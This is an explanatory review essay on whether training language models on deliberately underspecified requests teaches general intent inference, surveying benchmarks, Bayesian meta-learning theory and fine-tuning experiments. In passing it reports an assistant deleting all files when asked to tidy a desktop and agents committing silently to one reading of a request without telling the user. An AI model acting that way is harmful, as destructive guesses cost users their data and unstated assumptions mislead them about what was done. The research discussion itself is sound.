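# Does training on deliberately underspecified tasks teach general intent inference?

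## What an underspecified task is, and what would count as a general skill

An underspecified task is a request that fits two or more goals, so the words alone don't show which one the person wants. People often give AI systems such requests. Some developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now deliberately train on them by removing something from a complete request and rewarding the model for recovering it. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model a general skill of working out what people want or only habits tied to the training data.

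The request "clean up the old files" is underspecified. The person may want the files deleted, archived or sorted into folders. "Old" might mean files nobody has opened for a year, or drafts that a later version has replaced. Someone with a full disk and someone tidying a shared drive before an audit could type the same words and want opposite things. The *intent* is the outcome the person wants, including the part left unsaid. *Intent inference* means working that out from the request, its context, examples or answers to questions.

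Developers worry about similar cases. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, describes the same hazard, noting that the instruction "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes the broader point that models need to understand intentions to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

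Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the web and writes long cited reports. They kept 203 cases in which a researcher rephrased a request after seeing an answer, and in 176 of these the final wording added information. The first wording lacked scope (a period, place or population) in 45% of the 176, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The sample is tiny, and because it includes only rephrased requests, the figures show what these researchers left out but not how often they left something out.

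### Ambiguous tasks, ambiguous inputs and missing facts

A task can be clear while the material it applies to is ambiguous. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". If the task is to say whose phone it was, the task is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain the answer. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of such ambiguities, including whether "John and Anna are married" implies that they are a couple. Human judges accepted only 32% of the attempts by GPT-4, the newest model tested at the time, to write out the separate readings, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. This result is about reading sentences and bears only indirectly on intent, since a model could list both meanings of a sentence and still do the wrong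 task with it.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a different distinction, between a request with several valid readings and one that lacks a fact needed to finish the work. Both are underspecified in the sense used here, because a missing fact also leaves several goals possible. The paper sorts missing facts by whether they concern the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. The clean-up request lacks all four kinds, since it doesn't specify whether to delete or archive, what counts as old, which folder to clean, or who else uses it.

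Removing information from a request can produce a different, clear request instead of an underspecified one, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". To tell these cases apart, Pu and colleagues ran agents on each shortened task several times and compared their end states. If every run failed, they classed the missing information as outcome-critical. If some runs succeeded and the end states differed, they classed it as divergent. If all succeeded, they classed it as benign, since the agents could evidently fill it in. They discarded tasks where every run reached the same end state and correctly completed the shortened request as written. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become new, clear tasks. A dataset builder who skips this check risks penalising a model for correctly following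 a clear request.

### Four possible responses

Faced with an underspecified task, a model can infer the intent and act on it, ask a clarifying question first, set out several readings, or state an assumption and go ahead. Which of these is best depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of asking a question *a* as

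$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

where *h* is the conversation so far, *o* the user's answer, and *U(y)* the worth of outcome *y* to the user. The first term is the best result the model can expect once it has the answer; the second is the best it can expect by acting now. Asking whether "clean up" means "delete" has a high value, because nobody can undo a wrong guess. Asking what to name the archive folder has almost none. The formula leaves out the nuisance of the interruption, which for a trivial question can exceed the gain.

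In the dialogues studied in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), human participants seldom asked what an ambiguous phrase meant and mostly acted on an assumption. The number of questions asked is therefore a poor measure of skill.

Success at one response also doesn't guarantee success at another. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the ambiguous ones fairly reliably, commonly 60–80% of the time, though they also flagged many clear ones. When given only the question, the same models nearly always answered it. Even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models were old (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and their contemporaries), so the rates may have changed, but the relevant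 finding here is the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it.

An agent that notices a task is underspecified still has to ask a useful question. In *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, some agents detected a problem but then asked something like "Can you provide more details?", which doesn't tell the user what information is missing. This may be partly because it is easier to detect that a requirement is vague than to identify which part is vague. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), GPT-4 detected 43.9% of vague coding requirements on one test set but identified the vague part in only 15.2%.

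Stating an assumption has its own weaknesses. Wen and colleagues found that, in three of four conditions, research agents that stated an assumption lost more answer quality than agents that noticed no gap. Selection probably explains much of this, because the gaps that agents notice are likely to be the serious ones, but stating the assumption did not prevent the loss. Other agents notice a gap and never tell the user. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, measures noticing and telling separately. On one of its test suites, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged the gap in its working in 64% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%, but the agents still tended to commit to one reading in their final answers without telling the user.

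The broadest comparison is *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was fully specified, and the other had a single change that meant the agent should refuse or ask. The change could be a missing parameter or an ambiguous verb, but also a broken tool or conflicting records. The models did the clear tasks correctly 80.6% of the time and held back correctly 59.1% of the time, and within a model the two kinds of success were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.10). Some good outcomes were accidental, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". For example, when told to "finalize" something, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the safe reading and saved it without sending it, but never mentioned the other reading. A correct result on a single request is therefore weak evidence that a model inferred the user's intent.

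### How developers train on such tasks

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and training makes those that score well more likely. Preference data record which of two or more responses a person or a model judged better, and developers use them to train a model towards the preferred kind. With in-context learning, the model adapts to examples or instructions in the prompt without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

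Much of the training on underspecified tasks also needs someone to answer questions. A simulated user is a language model that plays that person. It usually has access to the *hidden specification*, the full description of what the person wants, which the training environment withholds from the model under training. Pranav M R and colleagues start from a very detailed description of an image, split it into separate details, remove some, and rewrite the rest as a natural request. The model may question a simulated user, which holds the full description but volunteers nothing. It then writes its best reconstruction of the full description and earns the reward

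$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{total weight of the removed details that the model recovered}}{\text{total weight of all the removed details}}$$

Each detail has a weight that reflects its importance, and a judge model checks whether the reconstruction contains it. A model scores 1 if it recovers every detail and 0 if it recovers none.

### Three meanings of ambiguity in training data

"Ambiguous training data" can describe situations that teach quite different things.

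The first is **resolvable ambiguity**, in which the request is vague but the prompt or dialogue contains evidence that settles it. For example, the request "clean up the old files" may appear alongside a message complaining about a full disk, or a simulated user may be available to answer questions. Labelled examples can also provide the evidence. If the sentence "The duck is in the canyon" has the label X, the label could mark an animal or an outdoor location, and the label on a later sentence about an animal indoors shows which. A model that ignores such evidence scores badly, so training pushes it to use the evidence.

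With a **fixed default**, the request is vague and one answer always earns the reward. If every clean-up in the data ends in archiving, a model can archive without looking at anything else and get full marks. The training that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.3-Codex comes close to this. A simulated user made edits that conflicted with the coding model's work, and the model earned reward for not reverting them. That is a sensible rule, but nothing in the reward as described requires the model to work out which edits the user cared about. (OpenAI added separate prompting so that the model would clarify conflicts with the user.)

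Behaviour that looks like a default is widespread. Coding agents in *ClarEval* silently took "clean up" to mean one particular command, which drops incomplete rows from a table. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements, but that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. A developer whose unstated wishes happen to match the default may think the model understood them, until an update changes the default. Neither study traced the behaviour to particular training examples, so fixed rewards are only a plausible cause.

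The remaining case is **unsettled supervision**, where the training signal fits several goals and nothing in the data shows which one the developer meant, even though each request may look clear. Suppose every file in the training set that nobody has opened for a year is also a superseded draft. A model that learned to check dates and a model that learned to check versions would score identically, so training does not determine which one the developer gets. Tamkin and colleagues describe shortcut learning as a form of this, such as when a classifier meant to recognise objects succeeds on its training pictures by detecting a watermark.

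Only resolvable ambiguity trains inference directly, and even then a model may instead learn a *surface cue*, a feature of wording, format or source that predicts the right response in the training data without bearing on intent. If simulated users who want files deleted always write shorter messages, a model can learn to rely on message length instead of looking for the reason behind the request. Its scores on the training distribution would be the same either way.

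### A scale of transfer

To tell these apart, researchers look for held-out transfer, which is improvement on tasks absent from training. The term isn't very informative unless the reader knows how the new tasks differ from the training tasks.

| Step | What changes between training and test | Example for a model trained on file clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| New items | The individual requests | Other folders and file names |
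| New features, same format | The feature that settles the intent | File owner decides, where age decided before |
| New dataset, same task | Who wrote the requests, and how | Clean-up requests from another company |
| New domain | The subject matter | Travel bookings |
| New kind of missing information | What the request leaves out | The folder is missing, where the action was missing before |
| Real people | Who makes the request and answers questions | Employees with their own wording and limited patience |

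The steps run roughly from near to far transfer, but a study can reach the last one without passing the others. Pranav M R and colleagues trained on simulated users and tested with 76 people, which measures transfer to real people, but only within image generation. AmbiBench, Tamkin and colleagues' sentence-labelling test, reaches only the second step when the test features are new and the template stays the same. The kind of missing information has its own row because difficulty varies widely with the kind of problem. In Liu and colleagues' *AgentAbstain* tests, average success on both halves of a pair ranged from 28% for conflicting evidence to 67% for insufficient tools.

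A general skill of intent inference would show up as gains on the farther steps of the scale, from a model that changes its response when the evidence changes and doesn't question clear requests. A habit of questioning every request would not count, even if it transferred, because it raises scores on any test made up only of vague requests, whatever the domain. Paired tasks guard against this. *AgentAbstain* gives a model credit only if it handles both the clear and the altered version of a task, so always acting or always holding back scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

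Researchers could read the existing results in three ways. Training on underspecified tasks may teach a general skill of intent inference that carries over to domains and kinds of underspecification not in the training data. It may instead teach narrow patterns, such as defaults and surface cues, that stop working on tasks unlike those in the training data. Or models may have already learned to infer intent in earlier training, so that the extra training mainly changes whether they ask, flag an assumption or go ahead.

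## The case that ambiguous training data teaches a general skill

From their AmbiBench experiments, Tamkin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on ambiguous tasks may give a model "a generalized capacity" to resolve different kinds of ambiguity. Two Google researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), made a stronger claim about a later experiment in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. They wrote that the skills their models acquired "were not task-specific" and that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference", the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. There is also a mathematical argument for expecting the skill to be general.

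### Why the best predictor infers the goal

Meta-learning means training across many tasks so that a model learns to identify and solve a new task from little evidence. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what this kind of training rewards. Each training episode begins with a hidden goal θ, which occurs with probability P(θ). One user wants the old files deleted, another wants them archived. The goal then shapes the whole episode *x*, from the user's remarks to the response that counts as correct. The model gives the episode a probability π(*x*), and its penalty is the log loss, −log π(*x*), which is large when the model thought the actual outcome unlikely. Averaged over episodes, the loss is

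$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\log \pi(x) \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x), \qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x\mid\theta)$$

The right-hand side equals a constant plus a measure of the mismatch between π and P, and the mismatch is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when π = P. Given the evidence so far, written *x* with the subscript <*t*, the ideal model's prediction for the next step is

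$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

The ideal model estimates how probable each goal is given the evidence, predicts what would follow under each goal, and averages those predictions, weighted by the goals' probabilities. Suppose half the users in training want deletion and half want archiving, and that 60% of the first group and 10% of the second mention a full disk. When a user mentions a full disk, the ideal model puts the probability of deletion at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. A model that predicts well enough will behave as if it followed this rule, even if nobody labels the goals or programs the rule.

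The formula also suggests why a developer might want ambiguous requests. If every training request states its goal, the remark about the full disk adds no information about the goal, so a model that ignores such remarks has no higher loss than one that uses them. When the request leaves the goal open, the model can predict better only by using the remark.

Evidence alone rarely determines the answer, though. Ortega and colleagues point out that a fourth-degree polynomial continues the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 29. People expect 5 because they have a strong sense of which patterns are common. A meta-trained model gets its equivalent, the prior P(θ), from the tasks it trained on, so a skewed set of training tasks will skew its guesses.

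Over an episode, the ideal model's total loss exceeds that of a model that knew the goal from the start by at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits, where P(θ) is the prior probability of the goal. The limit is three bits for a goal that one in eight training users had, however long the conversation runs, and there is no limit for a goal that no training user had. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true goal is among those the model trained on, so their result covers new users and new evidence within a known range of goals. A model with a general skill would also have to do well outside that range, which the derivation does not cover.

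In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the same reasoning to ordinary language models, which learn from documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognises the type of document early predicts the rest better. When a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model can use what it learned from documents to infer that a nationality should follow "Marie Curie was".

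For a simplified family of documents, Xie and colleagues proved that the error of such predictions approaches the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows. The proof mainly requires that each example distinguish the intended pattern from the alternatives more than the prompt's unnatural format obscures the difference. This condition fails when two patterns agree on every example, as with the unopened files that were all superseded drafts, and more examples of the same kind don't help. The theorem also implies that ordinary pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, already exercises the skill, so it is harder to credit special ambiguous datasets with creating it.

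Real training only approximates the ideal predictor. The theory, as restated in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), requires a network expressive enough to represent that predictor and training that fully converges. Networks can get close under controlled conditions. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), meta-trained networks matched the predictions of two general Bayesian algorithms.

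In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from about 12,000 related random processes and compared the predictions with the exact Bayesian answer. The predictions matched it on the first few symbols, drifted away while many processes still fitted the sequence, and came back as the evidence built up. The gap appeared at all four model sizes. Training on more short sequences, where ambiguity is highest, brought no significant improvement. These were small networks trained on artificial data, so the result may not hold for large language models, but it is a direct case of extra ambiguous data failing to teach better inference.

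### Earlier systems that built ambiguity in

Researchers were designing ambiguous training tasks before large language models became common. *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) extends MAML, a method that searches for initial weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few training steps. MAML produces one solution per task, even when the examples fit several. The extension, PLATIPUS, learns a distribution over initial weights and adds noise, so repeated runs on the same examples can produce different plausible solutions.

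To test it, they used photographs with labelled attributes, such as whether the person wears a hat. The correct rule in each task depended on two attributes, but the positive examples shared three, so any of three pairs could explain them. They then counted how many of the three explanations appeared among the sampled classifiers.

| Method | Explanations found, out of 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
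| MAML | 1.00 | 89.0% |
| MAML with added noise | 1.89 | 84.3% |
| PLATIPUS | 1.94 | 87.8% |

With noise alone, a system found nearly as many explanations as PLATIPUS did. The specialised training let PLATIPUS find them while losing little accuracy, which is harder than producing variety, because a system can do that by guessing wildly.

Finn and colleagues also used disagreement between the sampled solutions to decide what to ask. In a curve-fitting task, PLATIPUS requested the curve's value where its samples differed most. Over the first one to three requests, its error fell much faster than that of MAML, which picked points at random. This is an early, numerical version of asking a clarifying question about the point on which candidate answers disagree.

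Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied something closer to intent in the everyday sense. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's goal, expressed as a reward function, from demonstrations. A few demonstrations usually fit many goals. If someone walks around a patch of grass to reach a door, they may dislike grass or may have taken the shortest route. Xu and colleagues used demonstrations of many tasks to train a network's initial weights, so that a few more training steps on one set of demonstrations gave a reward function that explained a second set from the same task.

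They tested the method, MandRIL, in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to a place or object, or carry an object between locations. After training on 1,004 tasks and seeing five demonstrations of each new task, the agent succeeded 82.6% of the time in houses absent from training, compared with 76.5% for a network that learned each task from scratch. Most of the gain came from the carrying tasks (56.3% against 48.1%), and the two were almost level on simple navigation. In a second, simpler tile-based world with game characters, MandRIL kept its advantage when the characters were new, but learning from scratch caught up at around 20 demonstrations. This fits the theory, since a learned prior should help most when there are few demonstrations.

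Conventional pretraining is the most useful comparison for the general-skill position. Xu and colleagues trained another network on the same earlier tasks to do well on average, without optimising it to adapt. It later succeeded 73.3% of the time in the new houses, less often than a network trained from scratch. Experience of many tasks was therefore not enough, and the benefit depended on training a network to work out a new goal from a few demonstrations. However, the test goals came from the same family as the training goals, as the method assumes.

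### AmbiBench

Tamkin and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2022. Those models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still the founding one for this position because it compared training on ambiguous data with training on a matched set of unambiguous data.

In each of AmbiBench's six tasks, a model labels sentences X or Y according to one feature. Every sentence also contains a second feature that could explain the labels, and the six features form three fixed pairs.

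| First feature | Second feature | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal | Indoor or outdoor location | The duck is in the canyon |
| Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" | She is in the museum with the rabbi |
| Proper or common noun | Negated or affirmed | The student was not in the restaurant |

In the main test, the model received up to 20 labeled sentences and an instruction that did not say which feature determined the label. Suppose a sentence about a photographer in a restaurant is labeled Y and one about a mountain lion in a river is labeled X. The label could depend on the subject or the location. If a sentence about a hiker in a cave is then labeled X, the label must depend on the location, because the hiker is human like the photographer but outdoors like the mountain lion.

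Such a deciding example usually arrives quickly. Each feature takes either value with probability ½, independently of the other. The first sentence never settles the task. Each later sentence either pairs the features in the same way as the first, which leaves both explanations standing, or breaks the pairing, which eliminates one. (A sentence with both features reversed keeps the pairing, as the mountain lion does above.) The chance that the task is still undetermined after *n* labelled sentences is therefore

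$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

This comes to 50% after two sentences, 12.5% after four, and about 0.2% after ten, so an ideal learner would be nearly perfect well before the twentieth sentence. Tamkin and colleagues compared the models with a "Bayesian oracle" that guesses at random until the task is settled and is always right afterwards. In the early rounds, this oracle scores slightly lower than an ideal learner would, because both explanations predict the same label for half of all new sentences, and a learner can get those right without knowing which feature matters.

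Every model fell well short of the oracle. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, had been trained on human feedback (example responses and ratings from people). It beat the 96 human participants, though Tamkin and colleagues caution that the participants may have been tired or distracted. The 175-billion-parameter model davinci, without this training, did much worse. But human feedback lowered performance in a smaller model, curie, so it wasn't sufficient by itself.

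Tamkin and colleagues were surprised that text-davinci-002 performed so well, because OpenAI described such models as trained to follow instructions and did not mention resolving ambiguity from examples. They conjectured that the training data had included some ambiguous tasks by accident. OpenAI had reported that some of its crowdsourced prompts combined an instruction with a few worked examples. If some of those instructions were vague, the model would have had to infer the task from the examples.

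OpenAI hadn't released the data, so the researchers tested a related claim, that a small amount of ambiguous data could close the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002. They fine-tuned davinci on four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two. They did this three times, so that each pair of tasks was used once as the test. Each training set contained 272 prompts, 68 per task, each with between 4 and 20 labelled sentences. In all three splits, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 on features it had never seen in fine-tuning, and it appeared to outperform text-davinci-002 over the first eight sentences of a prompt.

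The control was a davinci model fine-tuned on the same number of prompts, with the same sentence patterns and letters, but only one feature varied within each prompt. If location decided the labels, for instance, all the subjects might be human. This model had just as much practice at learning from labelled examples, but it showed no improvement on the held-out tasks.

### How much the AmbiBench result supports

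The control is strong evidence that ambiguity mattered in this experiment. It rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the 272 prompts only taught davinci the format, because the control prompts taught the format too. A preference for particular features, such as location over subject, can't explain the gain either, because the test features were new.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the ambiguous training prompts helped because they resembled the test prompts more closely than the control prompts did, rather than because they were ambiguous. Two features varied in both the test prompts and the ambiguous training prompts, but only one varied in the control model's training prompts. A third training set could have separated the two explanations by varying both features and including an instruction that named the one that counted.

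The larger difficulty is inferring a general capacity from this result. The held-out tasks used new features but kept almost everything else, including short templated sentences, the same two letters and an instruction that withheld the category. Each task had exactly two candidate features, and the examples nearly always settled which one counted. A model could succeed by learning to check which of two varying properties goes with the letter X. That is real inference from evidence, and it did carry over to new features, so calling it a "surface cue" would be unfair. But it is only the second step on the scale of transfer. Someone who asks for a folder to be cleaned up doesn't supply two possible meanings or 20 labelled examples.

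Tamkin and colleagues also ran a small experiment that suggests what a less artificial test might involve. They gave text-davinci-002 two examples of a command that creates online storage for a named person. Both people had Japanese names, and both commands placed the storage in Japan. The user might have wanted every customer's storage in Japan, or each customer's storage near where they seemed to live. For the next customer, the model picked another region far more often when the name was White American than when it was Indian or Greek. Adding an example that placed storage in Japan for a name of the same origin nearly stopped the model from picking other regions for names of that origin. They proposed fine-tuning on ambiguous examples like these as future work but didn't try it, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the more artificial tasks would have helped.

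Models could also label examples correctly without being able to state the task. After 20 examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models to name the withheld category. The models sometimes succeeded for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the rest, even where their labels were accurate. An assistant that can't say what it has inferred can't easily check it with the user, so stating the task would need its own training or test.

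### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the AmbiBench fine-tuning experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. A repeat would need harder tasks, because newer models probably do better on the original ones before any fine-tuning. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model with no special training on ambiguity, on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. Some verbs have the same form in both tenses, so an example that uses one also fits the simpler task of copying the word. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the model still gave the right answer 95% of the time. When the researchers replaced its internal representations of the unambiguous examples with ones from ambiguous prompts, accuracy fell almost to zero. The model had been relying on the few examples that showed which task was meant, which davinci had to be fine-tuned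 to do.

The closest modern extension, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), concerns preferences. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user. The flights differed in departure time, duration, stops and price. The user's preferences were hidden, but after each round the model was shown which flight the user had chosen. Because there were only 624 possible users, Qiu and colleagues could also build an exact Bayesian assistant, which kept a probability for every set of preferences and updated it after each choice.

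They fine-tuned three models in two ways. One version of each model imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user would choose. The other imitated the Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes in early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds, where guessing would score 33%.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the true choices | Fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
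|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The Bayesian assistant improved from 58% to 81%, and human participants, who saw a subset of the users, improved from 39% to 47%. Without fine-tuning, the three models learned almost nothing from the user's choices, even when they were told to reason step by step or given 30 rounds instead of five. The fine-tuning result supports the general-skill position better than AmbiBench does in one respect, because the models had to weigh several preferences at once and their recommendations kept improving as evidence accumulated.

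With ten conversations per user, training on imperfect guesses led to better recommendations than training on correct answers. In theory, both should do equally well given unlimited data, because log loss on the true choices is lowest when a model predicts with the posterior. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that educated guesses teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its view. The guesses are probably also easier to learn from. In the first round, the evidence isn't enough to determine which flight the user will choose, so the correct answer looks partly random to the model, while the Bayesian assistant's recommendation follows from the evidence available. If so, hiding part of what the user wants creates a reason to infer it, but how much a model learns also depends on the target responses.

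The fine-tuned models also did better at recommending hotels and at a shopping task with real products, neither of which was in the fine-tuning data. Van Steenkiste and Linzen base their claim of a general skill mainly on this result. It reaches the fourth step on the scale, a new domain, and the shopping task is complex enough that nobody could easily write down the Bayesian solution. But the user still left out the same kind of information, how much they cared about various features of a product, and the model still chose from a list and then found out the right answer. Both fine-tuned versions also trained with hidden preferences, so comparing them doesn't show how a model would have done after equal practice with openly stated preferences.

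A model could reach these scores without representing the user's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Qiu and colleagues' models represent them. It uses probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information these contain. In Gemma, the probes recovered estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned versions, more accurately in the one trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant. The probes recovered no such signal from the original model.

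Some of this information also affected behaviour. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a particular belief about the user into the Bayesian-trained model, its recommendations shifted partly in the expected direction. Moving beliefs from that model into the one trained on true choices improved the second model's recommendations, though not to the level of the first's. The model trained on true choices also held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected, so part of its weakness was an inability to act on what it had inferred.

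This is good evidence that the training taught more than a surface pattern, at least for flights. It isn't conclusive, because how well the probes could read a model's beliefs didn't significantly predict how closely its choices followed the Bayesian ones. All of these tests used the flight task, so they don't show whether the same internal estimates produce the gains in hotels and shopping.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the approach to choosing questions. Its Bayesian teacher picks the question expected to yield the most information, and a language model learns to imitate both the teacher's questions and its beliefs. The tasks include recommending films, working out a hidden circuit and guessing a word. The training episodes are synthetic, and none come from the test benchmarks. But someone has to specify, for each task, the possible answers and how the evidence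 bears on them. That is feasible for a word game with a fixed vocabulary, but for a request such as "clean up the old files", listing what the person might mean is a large part of the problem. A model that learned only to choose among goals supplied by a teacher would still have to produce that list.

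## The case that training teaches narrow patterns

The derivation behind the general-skill position also supports a more sceptical one. The ideal predictor relies partly on the mix of goals it met in training, so it predicts that new users will want the same things as the training users. A model could infer goals perfectly in training and still have learned something narrow. Real models may not infer goals even in training, because they can often score well by using a prompt's format instead of the evidence about the goal.

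### A learner with the wrong expectations

Suppose a model learns to finish clean-up jobs that users have started. Each user follows either the age rule, which is to delete files that nobody has opened for a year, or the version rule, which is to delete drafts that a later version has replaced. In training, 90% of users follow the age rule. Users make mistakes, so only 90% of their choices fit their own rule.

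A new user deletes a draft that they opened yesterday but that a later version has replaced. Someone following the version rule would do this 90% of the time, and someone following the age rule only 10% of the time, by mistake. The odds that this user follows the version rule are therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{version}\mid\text{deletion})}{P(\text{age}\mid\text{deletion})}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=1$$

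The deletion multiplies the model's odds on the version rule by nine, but this only brings them to even. A second deletion of the same kind multiplies them by nine again and raises the rule's probability to 90%.

The model's inference is correct for the users it trained on. But if new users are evenly split between the rules, it needs two deletions to become as confident as it should be after one. A more skewed training set would make this worse. If 99% of training users had followed the age rule, the model would give the version rule a probability of 45% after two deletions and 88% after three. A real user may provide only one.

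A reward for correct answers might not teach the model to use that hint at all. Suppose each training job contains one choice about a file on which the rules disagree, and the model earns a reward for naming the user's rule. If it always names the age rule, it is right 90% of the time. If it always goes by the user's choice, it is also right 90% of the time, and no other strategy does better. With evenly split users, the first strategy would be right 50% of the time and the second still 90%. (Log loss would favour using the hint even in training, because it rewards well-placed confidence.)

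### Regression with a limited set of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether real networks stay confined to the goals they trained on. They used linear regression, where the hidden goal is a list of eight numbers, *w*. Each prompt contains up to 16 examples of an input *x* and an output

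$$y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$$

and a transformer has to predict the output for the next input. In training, *w* always came from a fixed set of *M* lists, which the researchers had drawn at random beforehand. They varied *M*, then tested each transformer both on its training tasks and on newly drawn ones.

They compared its predictions with those of two ideal methods. The first knows the *M* training lists and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

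$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The second method is ridge regression, which is ideal when *w* could be any list from the distribution that produced the training set. It works from the examples alone:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where *X* and *y* now collect all the inputs and outputs in the prompt. The first method has the lower training loss, because training only ever uses the *M* lists. A transformer that fully minimised its loss would copy it and do badly on new tasks.

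This happened with up to about 64 training tasks. With more tasks, the transformer began to beat the first method on new tasks, and with about 32,000 it came close to ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on more data without adding tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression, so it got worse at new tasks. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data moved its predictions closer to ridge regression. A smaller network had a lower threshold. Below that threshold, its predictions first approached ridge regression during training and then drifted away, while above it they kept getting closer.

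The threshold rose to about 32,000 tasks for lists of 16 numbers and 65,000 for lists of 32. This growth is modest compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the length of the list. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but worsened performance. Making the smaller network deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more tasks.

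This experiment supports the narrow-pattern position because networks trained on few tasks learned only those tasks, and extra data made the problem worse. If each hidden goal counts as a task, a dataset of 100,000 clean-up requests with five hidden goals contains only five tasks. The experiment also supports the general-skill position, because training on a finite set of tasks was enough to teach a method that worked outside the set.

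Above the threshold, the transformer did well on new tasks because it did not fully minimise its training loss. This shows that a real network can be less narrow than the ideal learner in the worked example about deletions. But the result also weakens the theoretical argument for a general skill, which is that training pushes a model towards the ideal predictor. In this experiment, that predictor would have failed on new tasks.

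### Which kinds of variety help

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) derived a similar shift mathematically for a simplified transformer in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. The model tends to memorise its training tasks when there are few distinct ones, but learns new tasks from the prompt when there are many. In their analysis, the number of tasks at which the shift occurs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which fits the roughly linear growth that Raventós and colleagues measured.

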